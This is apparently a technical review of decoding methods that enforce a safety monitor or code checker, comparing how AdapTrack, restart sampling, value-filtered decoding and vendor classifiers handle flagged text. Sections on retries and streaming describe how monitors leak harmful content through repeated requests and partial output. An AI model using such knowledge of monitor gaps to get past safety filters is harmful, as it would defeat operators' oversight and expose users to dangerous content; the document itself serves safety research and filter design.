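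Every intermediate response passes the filter, and the distribution gets closer to the target with more revisions. However, it matches the target exactly only in the limit of infinitely many revisions, and Parys and colleagues object that the user has no way to know when to stop.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues tried three ways of choosing where to cut the response, using Llama 3.1 8B and ten revisions. Cutting at a uniformly random position reduced the KL divergence 2.1-fold compared with masking. Favouring positions where the model was uncertain reduced it 2.4-fold, and rewriting the whole response reduced it 5.1-fold. This is probably because a revision that keeps part of the response often keeps the choice that needs correcting.

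The ranking changed when they used the samples as test inputs for the database program SQLite. Cutting where the model was uncertain produced tests that ran 33.7% of the program's branches, the best result of the three, although its samples were further from the target than those from full rewriting. Masking reached 28.3% and ASAp 29.9%. Variations on one good input may be more useful than independent samples for finding untested code. For database queries, Parys and colleagues found that ten revisions gave correct answers 56.9% of the time, about the same as CARS, which needed only 1.11 responses per query.

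### AdapTrack

Li and colleagues' AdapTrack revises earlier tokens before the response is complete. It keeps estimates like U and stores the token it has chosen after each prefix. At each new prefix, it looks up all flagged next tokens and updates the estimates for the earlier prefixes. It then keeps each stored token with probability equal to the token's new probability divided by its old one, and otherwise picks a different token at that point. Unlike approximately aligned decoding, it makes these updates and reconsiders its choices even if the model has not drawn a flagged token.

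In the PyTorch example, once the checker has forbidden "rank" after "matrix_", the probability of starting with "matrix" falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. AdapTrack therefore keeps "matrix" with probability 0.55/60.46, or 0.91%. Otherwise it replaces "matrix", most likely with the start of the correct name, `linalg.matrix_rank`.

Li and colleagues prove that the method preserves the base model's ratios among the sequences it has explored. This guarantee is weaker than exactness, as the three-letter example with AAA flagged shows. If the model starts with AB, the response can finish without the system ever visiting AA. The system then doesn't lower the probability of A to account for the responses starting with A that fail, so A remains too likely as a first letter. The table compares the distribution of a single response under each method.

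| Method | AAB | ABA or ABB | Starts with B | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local rejection | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 0.107 |
| Approximately aligned decoding | 19.6% | 28.6% | 51.8% | 0.054 |
| Random walk with V̂ = 1, stopped at the first complete response | 18.8% | 28.1% | 53.1% | 0.045 |
| AdapTrack | 14.3% | 32.1% | 53.6% | 0.036 |
| Metropolis–Hastings, one full rewrite | 15.6% | 28.1% | 56.3% | 0.013 |
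| Restart sampling or CARS | 14.3% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 0 |

The order could differ for other rules and models.

On the test with renamed TensorFlow functions, AdapTrack raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 Coder 7B from 18.4% to 54.9%. Both figures come from greedy decoding, so they don't measure the sampling distribution directly. With random sampling, the chance that at least one of three attempts was right rose from 31.8% to 62.5%. Li and colleagues also tested a set of small programming and parsing problems, drawing 2,000 samples for each, and found that AdapTrack had a lower KL divergence from the target distribution than masking or ASAp.

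Better sampling cannot make up for a checker that rejects good code. On one programming benchmark, greedy decoding with StarCoder2 7B solved 56.7% of problems without a filter, 52.1% with masking and 54.4% with AdapTrack. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the checker.

### Safety systems that roll back flagged text

Several recent safety methods delete flagged text and continue from an earlier point. Most are designed to produce an acceptable response rather than a sample from P*, but for some we can work out which distribution they sample from.

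*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies rules to AI agents' actions, such as the order in which they may call software tools. When a partly written call breaks a rule, the system goes back to the last acceptable part, such as a completed argument. The paper describes restarting the whole call as prohibitively expensive. If the system redraws the deleted part from the base model until it passes, the method is block redrawing with arguments as the blocks. A call can therefore keep an early argument that makes an acceptable ending very unlikely.

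*AGDecode* (2026) checks program code with a solver that sometimes times out. The paper proposes accepting tokens provisionally when this happens, then going back if a later check finds an error. If the system returns to the first invalid token and redraws it, the output distribution is still Q. If it returns to the last prefix that the solver has verified, it redraws a block whose length depends on the solver's speed.

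When the system in *CARE* clears its buffer after a flag, it also returns the model's internal state to the earlier point, so the deleted words cannot influence the new ones. With plain redrawing, this is block redrawing with a limited number of attempts. If the system draws a block up to N times and keeps the last draw even if it fails, a passing block x has probability

p(x|h) · [1 − (1 − A_b(h))^N] / A_b(h),

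and a flagged one has probability p(x|h) · (1 − A_b(h))^(N−1). When only 1% of continuations pass, five draws still leave flagged text 95% of the time. CARE's other options, such as changing the sampling temperature or the paper's own introspection method, draw the new block from different probabilities, so these formulas no longer apply.

The claim-by-claim method in *C-SafeGen* goes back unless the guard model's lowest score for an acceptable category exceeds its highest score for an unacceptable one by more than a set margin. The paper defines the task as minimising a score based on the guard, so the method does not aim for P*.

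Another approach is to train the model itself to backtrack. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backtracking for Safety*, train a model to return to a safer earlier point in its response. They argue that restarting is a poor fit when a long, otherwise harmless text contains a toxic passage, because it discards the harmless text too. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) trains a model to write a special token that means "go back X tokens". A separate program then removes those X tokens from what the user sees.

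In the second method, the deleted text stays in the model's context, so the replacement depends on words that the user never sees. Let r(z) be the probability that the trained model writes the raw text z, including deleted passages and commands. The user sees the response y with probability Σ r(z), where the sum runs over every z that leaves y after the deletions. This distribution depends entirely on the training, and nothing in the procedure ties it to P*. The response y may still fail a monitor's check, because the trained model decides when to go back. To enforce the check, an operator would still have to run the monitor on the visible text and decide what to do when it flags something.

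## When the exact conditional distribution is the wrong aim for a safety filter

Sampling exactly from P* is not the right aim for every prompt. When nearly everything the base model would write is harmful, most of the few responses that get past the monitor can be harmful too. In that case, refusing is better than returning an exact sample.

### The case for the target distribution

Of all distributions that produce only passing responses, P* has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, and it keeps the relative probabilities of those responses. If the base model tends toward short answers or a cautious tone, the filtered model keeps that tendency among the answers that remain. This matters because a safety monitor measures only safety, and Einbinder and colleagues point out that any intervention can harm other qualities, such as helpfulness, coherence and style.

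There are few objections to sampling from the exact conditional distribution, P*, on prompts that rarely lead to a flag. Departing from P* would add biases that nobody chose, such as local rejection's bias toward rephrased versions of flagged answers. But P* preserves the relative probabilities of all passing responses, including harmful ones that the monitor misses.

### How exact samples can be mostly harmful

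By Bayes' rule, the harmful share of the target distribution is

P*(harmful) = P(harmful) · P(pass | harmful) / V0.

Sampling from the exact conditional distribution multiplies the share of harmful answers by the pass rate of harmful answers divided by the pass rate of all answers. When the filter rejects nearly everything, the divisor is small, so the harmful share may fall only a little even if few harmful answers pass.

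Suppose the monitor misses 1% of harmful answers and passes every harmless one. It then reduces the ratio of harmful to harmless answers 100-fold on every prompt, but the result depends on where that ratio started:

| Harmful share before filtering | Share of responses that pass (V0) | Harmful share under P* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.1% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 49.7% |
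| 99.9% | 1.1% | 90.9% |

In the last row, the base model writes 999 harmful answers for every harmless one. The monitor catches 99% of the harmful answers, which leaves about ten for each harmless one, so 91% of the responses that pass are harmful.

Stop-and-refuse changes the base model more than P* does, as measured by KL divergence. Suppose half of the harmless answers to this prompt are the same standard refusal, which stop-and-refuse gives almost every time. The KL divergence from the base model is then 4.5 for P* and 7.5 for stop-and-refuse. Minimising this divergence therefore favours P*, even though the operator wants to change the base model's behaviour on this prompt.

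### What retries do

Suppose the system draws up to k responses to this prompt and refuses if the monitor flags all of them.

| Tries allowed | Harmful answer | Harmless answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 89.5% |
| 100 | 60.8% | 6.1% | 33.1% |
| No limit | 90.9% | 9.1% | none |

The number of tries changes only how often the system refuses, as on any prompt, so there are always about ten harmful answers for each harmless one. A better sampler can't improve on the last row, because any method that samples from P* and always returns a response has the probabilities in that row. Local rejection would do even worse, since 99.9% of its answers would be harmful if it always found a wording that passes.

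### Repeated flags are evidence about the prompt

A high rejection rate is itself a reason to refuse. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is like the one above, and the others always lead to harmless answers. Suppose also that the monitor mistakenly flags 1% of harmless answers, whatever the prompt. The table shows what one more attempt would yield after several flags in a row.

| Flags so far | Chance that this is the harmful kind of prompt | Next answer is harmless and passes | Next answer is harmful and passes |
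|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 98.9% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 90.1% | 0.09% |
| 2 | 90.7% | 9.3% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

After one flag, a retry is about 1,000 times as likely to produce a harmless answer as a harmful one, so trying again is reasonable unless a harmful answer would do extreme damage. After three flags, a harmful answer is five times as likely as a harmless one. A system that restarts until something passes doesn't use this evidence, although it is available.

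The calculation assumes that false flags are independent between attempts. But if a monitor misclassifies a question about a poisoning in a detective novel as a real request, it may flag every answer, and repeated flags are then much weaker evidence of harm.

An operator who doesn't know how common harmful prompts are can still estimate the flag rate of a single prompt. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, do this for the chance of a harmful output, using the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to estimate a probability from repeated trials. If the monitor flags all n of n responses, the lower end of the interval with confidence 1 − α is

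(α/2)^(1/n).

At 99% confidence, ten flags in ten attempts mean that the prompt's flag rate is at least 59%, but two flags in two attempts show only that it is at least 7%. Nazeri and colleagues, who designed their method for testing models before release, found that sampling gives little information about rare harm. For one prompt, they saw four harmful responses at a sampling temperature of 1.0 but none at 0.7, so the lower bound at 0.7 was zero. Their algorithm searches for harmful continuations and adds up their probabilities, which gives a lower bound that holds with certainty.

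### Blocking tokens that will probably lead to a flag

Value-filtered decoding, the threshold filter of Einbinder and colleagues, redraws every token x for which V(hx) is below c and limits how often this alters responses that would have been safe anyway. This is a different aim from sampling from P*.

In the example where 10% of answers are harmful, V is 0.01 after a harmful opening and 1 after a harmless one. With c = 0.1, the filter blocks the harmful opening, so the share of harmful answers falls to zero. Under P*, that share is 0.11%, because P* keeps the harmful answers that the monitor misses. Value-filtered decoding removes them because they share an opening with many answers that the monitor catches. Flags on similar answers therefore count against an answer under value-filtered decoding, but not under exact conditioning.

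By the earlier bound, a filter with exact values of V alters at most a fraction c/(1 − c) · (1 − V0)/V0 of the passing responses. For V0 = 0.9 and c = 0.1, this is 1/81, or about 1.2%. In the example with the harmful opening, where V0 is 0.901, the filter alters 0.11% of the passing responses, all of which are harmful answers that the monitor missed.

The bound gives no protection when V0 is low. For the prompt with 99.9% harmful answers, the bound exceeds 100%, so the filter may alter every response that would have passed. A safety filter should be free to do this on such a prompt.

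### Why this does not sample from P*

Value-filtered decoding is local rejection with a stricter monitor. Among the tokens that meet the threshold, it uses the base model's probabilities and ignores differences in V. In the two-letter example where the monitor flags AA, no threshold gives AB its target probability of 1/3. V is 1/2 after an A, so a threshold of 0.5 or lower changes nothing at the first letter, and AB still has probability 1/2. A higher threshold blocks A, so AB never appears.

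If the values of V were exact and draws were unlimited, every finished response would pass at any threshold above zero, because V is 0 for a finished response that fails. The threshold would affect only how early the filter intervenes. In practice, when all 40 candidates fail, the filter falls back to the best of them, which can undo much of the benefit.

For the prompt with 99.9% harmful answers, even a filter with exact values of V would find a harmless opening within 40 draws only 3.9% of the time. Otherwise, it would emit a harmful opening and then search for a wording that passes, which it would find in 33% of those cases. Overall, about 32% of requests would get a harmful answer that passes, and another 64% would get flagged text.

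A system could avoid both outcomes by refusing when all candidates fail at the opening. It could also refuse as soon as V falls below c, without redrawing. Its completed responses would follow the base model conditioned on V never falling below c, which is the exact target for the stricter monitor. The 1.2% limit would still apply, but to the share of passing responses that the system refuses.

### Measured results

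Einbinder and colleagues estimate V with a small network that takes the base model's internal state as input. The network's predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and the position in the response.

To set the threshold c despite these errors, they record the lowest estimate along each of several hundred safe responses, then choose the highest c with at most a share α of these minimums below it, with a small correction for the sample size. With any estimator, the filter then alters at most a share α of safe responses on average over prompts, as long as new safe responses resemble the sample. It could still alter far more than that share on a sensitive topic.

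The experiments used open models such as Mistral 7B and three sets of prompts. A language model judged whether each response was harmless. The table compares one threshold setting per dataset with a weak version of exponential reweighting, a method explained below.

| Dataset | Limit on altered safe responses (α) | Harmless: base model | Harmless: threshold | Harmless: exponential reweighting | Responses left unchanged by the threshold |
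|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 45% | 84% | 93.5% | 90.5% | 44% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 76% | 93.5% | 79.5% | 12% |
| BeaverTails | 65% | 86% | 92.5% | 88.5% | 31% |

With a limit of 5%, the filter left 81% to 85% of responses unchanged, but it barely reduced harm on BeaverTails, where 86.5% of the resulting responses were harmless. The three competing methods changed every response, and at similar levels of safety their responses differed more from the base model's.

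In one successful intervention, the prompt asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief. The base model generated a disclaimer that it did not endorse crime, followed by advice on planning a theft. The filtered version began with the same disclaimer but switched mid-sentence to tips on appraising and collecting jewellery.

The judging method limits these results. The same judge model labelled the estimator's training data and scored the final responses, so the filter may have learned the judge's mistakes. The researchers checked 280 responses and agreed with the judge on 91.4% of them. Under a separate prompt for helpfulness, complying with a harmful request counted as helpful, so part of the drop in helpfulness on HH-RLHF, from 50% with the 5% limit to 42% with the 85% limit, is what a safety filter should cause.

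### Exponential reweighting

A system can make failing responses less likely instead of blocking them. Training often aims for the distribution R that maximises the probability of passing minus KL(R‖P)/λ, where λ sets how much safety counts. The solution multiplies the probability of every passing response by e^λ and rescales. With V0 = 0.9 and λ = 2, the failing share falls from 10% to 1.5%. As λ grows, R approaches the exact conditional distribution P*.

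Sampling from this distribution one token at a time requires weighting each token by

1 + (e^λ − 1) · V(hx),

the average of e^λ for continuations that pass and 1 for those that fail. Controlled decoding, one of the methods in the comparison, uses e^(λV(hx)) instead. These weights depend on the difference between two values of V, while P* depends on their ratio. The table shows how strongly each rule favours the better of two tokens that the base model considers equally likely.

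| V of the two tokens | P* | e^(λV), λ = 2 | e^(λV), λ = 10 | Threshold c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 1 | 100 | 7.2 | about 20,000 | blocks the worse token |
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 10 | 1.02 | 1.09 | blocks both |
| 0.9 and 1 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 2.7 | 1 |

With a large λ, exponential reweighting nearly removes the harmful opening in the first row, but it also alters ordinary text, where V is high after both tokens. It makes almost no difference near a dead end, as in the second row. Einbinder and colleagues describe the two rules as solutions to different constraints. Exponential reweighting keeps the average V of the next token above c, while their filter requires every token's V to be above c.

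Errors in V also affect the rules differently. If every estimate is within η of the true value, then under exponential reweighting the total variation distance between the next-token distributions computed from the estimated and true values is at most tanh(λη/2), or about 0.24 for λ = 10 and η = 0.05. With a threshold, an error matters only if it moves a token's value across c, so the distance is zero when no token's value is close to c and can be large when many are.

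The researchers tested this by adding noise to the estimates. The threshold filter gave more harmless responses than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 settings, but this is weak evidence of robustness because controlled decoding was the weaker filter even without noise. They ran it with λ = 0.2, which can favour one token over another by a factor of at most 1.22. With the most noise, the threshold filter's score fell by six points on PKU-SafeRLHF and three on BeaverTails, while controlled decoding's score did not change on PKU-SafeRLHF and fell by 1.5 points on BeaverTails. Each score has a margin of error of about two points.

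### What deployed classifiers do after a flag

When a filter flags text, large providers mostly stop generating, withhold text or switch models. The documents that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for users and developers don't describe resampling flagged tokens from the same model.

Anthropic's default for developers is stop-and-refuse, but they can choose to have another model answer. Anthropic handles this in two ways. If the application isn't streaming, the second model answers without seeing the first model's partial text. A response y that passes the first model's classifier then has probability

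P(y) + (1 − V0) · P₂(y),

where P₂ is the second model's distribution, including its refusals. If the application is streaming and the flag comes mid-response, the second model continues from the text already written, though it may be more willing to change course.

For the prompt with 99.9% harmful answers, the second model would write nearly every response. Anthropic limits what a harmful answer could contain by switching to a less capable model. When a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 answers instead, because it is less capable in biology and can give less help to a malicious user. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the apps switch by default and show a notice. A user who turns switching off has to edit the flagged message or choose another model.

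The mixture affects anyone who measures the model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, published one set of scores that included answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35%, and the system switched models partway through.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's internal activations and can stop an unsafe answer during generation. It also mentions an option to retry on a less capable model. OpenAI built on these safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, when the activation classifiers flag a response, the stream pauses while a separate check decides whether to block or resume it. This fits OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, which tells users that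 a response continues after the check if it is safe and may otherwise not appear.

If the model resumes with its ordinary probabilities after a pause, the completed responses follow the target distribution for the two checks combined. Under the combined checks, a response fails only if the second check confirms a flag, so the second check can remove false alarms without any redrawing.

The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) also stops harmful output midway, by checking each new token as the model generates it. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) study a monitor that uses a model's attention patterns and adds less than 8% to the running time. They measure how much text the system still generates and how often that text contains errors, so the system is allowed not to answer.

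| What happens after a flag | Example | What the completed responses follow |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and refuse | Anthropic's default for developers | P* for the monitor |
| Pause, then resume or withhold | OpenAI | P* for the combined checks |
| New answer from another model | Anthropic, without streaming | a mixture of two models |
| Another model continues | Anthropic, with streaming | a mixture that depends on the flagged prefix |
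| Redraw a block of tokens | *CARE*, plain redrawing | local rejection on blocks, with limited retries |
| Redraw tokens with a low V | Einbinder and colleagues | local rejection with a stricter monitor |

### Retries by the user

Refusing at the first flag doesn't prevent a user from sending the same request again. For the prompt whose answers are harmful 99.9% of the time, ten requests with one try each have the same 9.5% chance of producing a harmful answer as one request with ten tries. An operator can limit this risk only by keeping track of earlier flags.

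After switching a conversation to a second model, Anthropic sends later requests in that conversation directly to the second model for about an hour, mainly to avoid paying for attempts that would fail again. It also charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. OpenAI tracks risky requests by organisation and, where the developer provides an identifier, by individual user. An organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk levels first gets errors and a warning. If the requests continue, it can lose access to the model, usually after seven days.

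### Text the user has already seen

The probabilities for completed responses leave out the fragments that a user reads before a flag. With one try, only 1% of requests with the 99.9% prompt produce a complete harmful answer that passes. But the monitor flags another 98.9%, and if the system shows text immediately, the user sees the beginning of a harmful answer in nearly all of those cases. With ten tries, a user would see an average of 9.4 flagged beginnings per request, which together might contain most of the content of one full answer.

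*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) acknowledges the problem for its own monitor, which checks the text at a few points and stops the stream if it raises an alarm. According to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, the company's guardrail software finishes all checks before showing any output by default, but developers can choose streaming, which is faster but less safe. For users who may be violating its policies, OpenAI can delay the whole stream until extra checks are complete, and no text appears if they fail. But OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns organisations whose data the company doesn't retain that an error can arrive in the middle of a stream.

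Withdrawing text is only partly effective, because the user may have already read or saved it. When Anthropic's second model continues a streamed answer, the earlier text remains part of the response. Flagging a harmful answer early reduces how much harmful text the user sees, without delaying ordinary responses. A monitor that stops generation when V falls below a threshold could do so at a harmful opening, before the answer contains any instructions. *FreoStream* works towards this by having a language model summarise the most likely continuation of a prefix.
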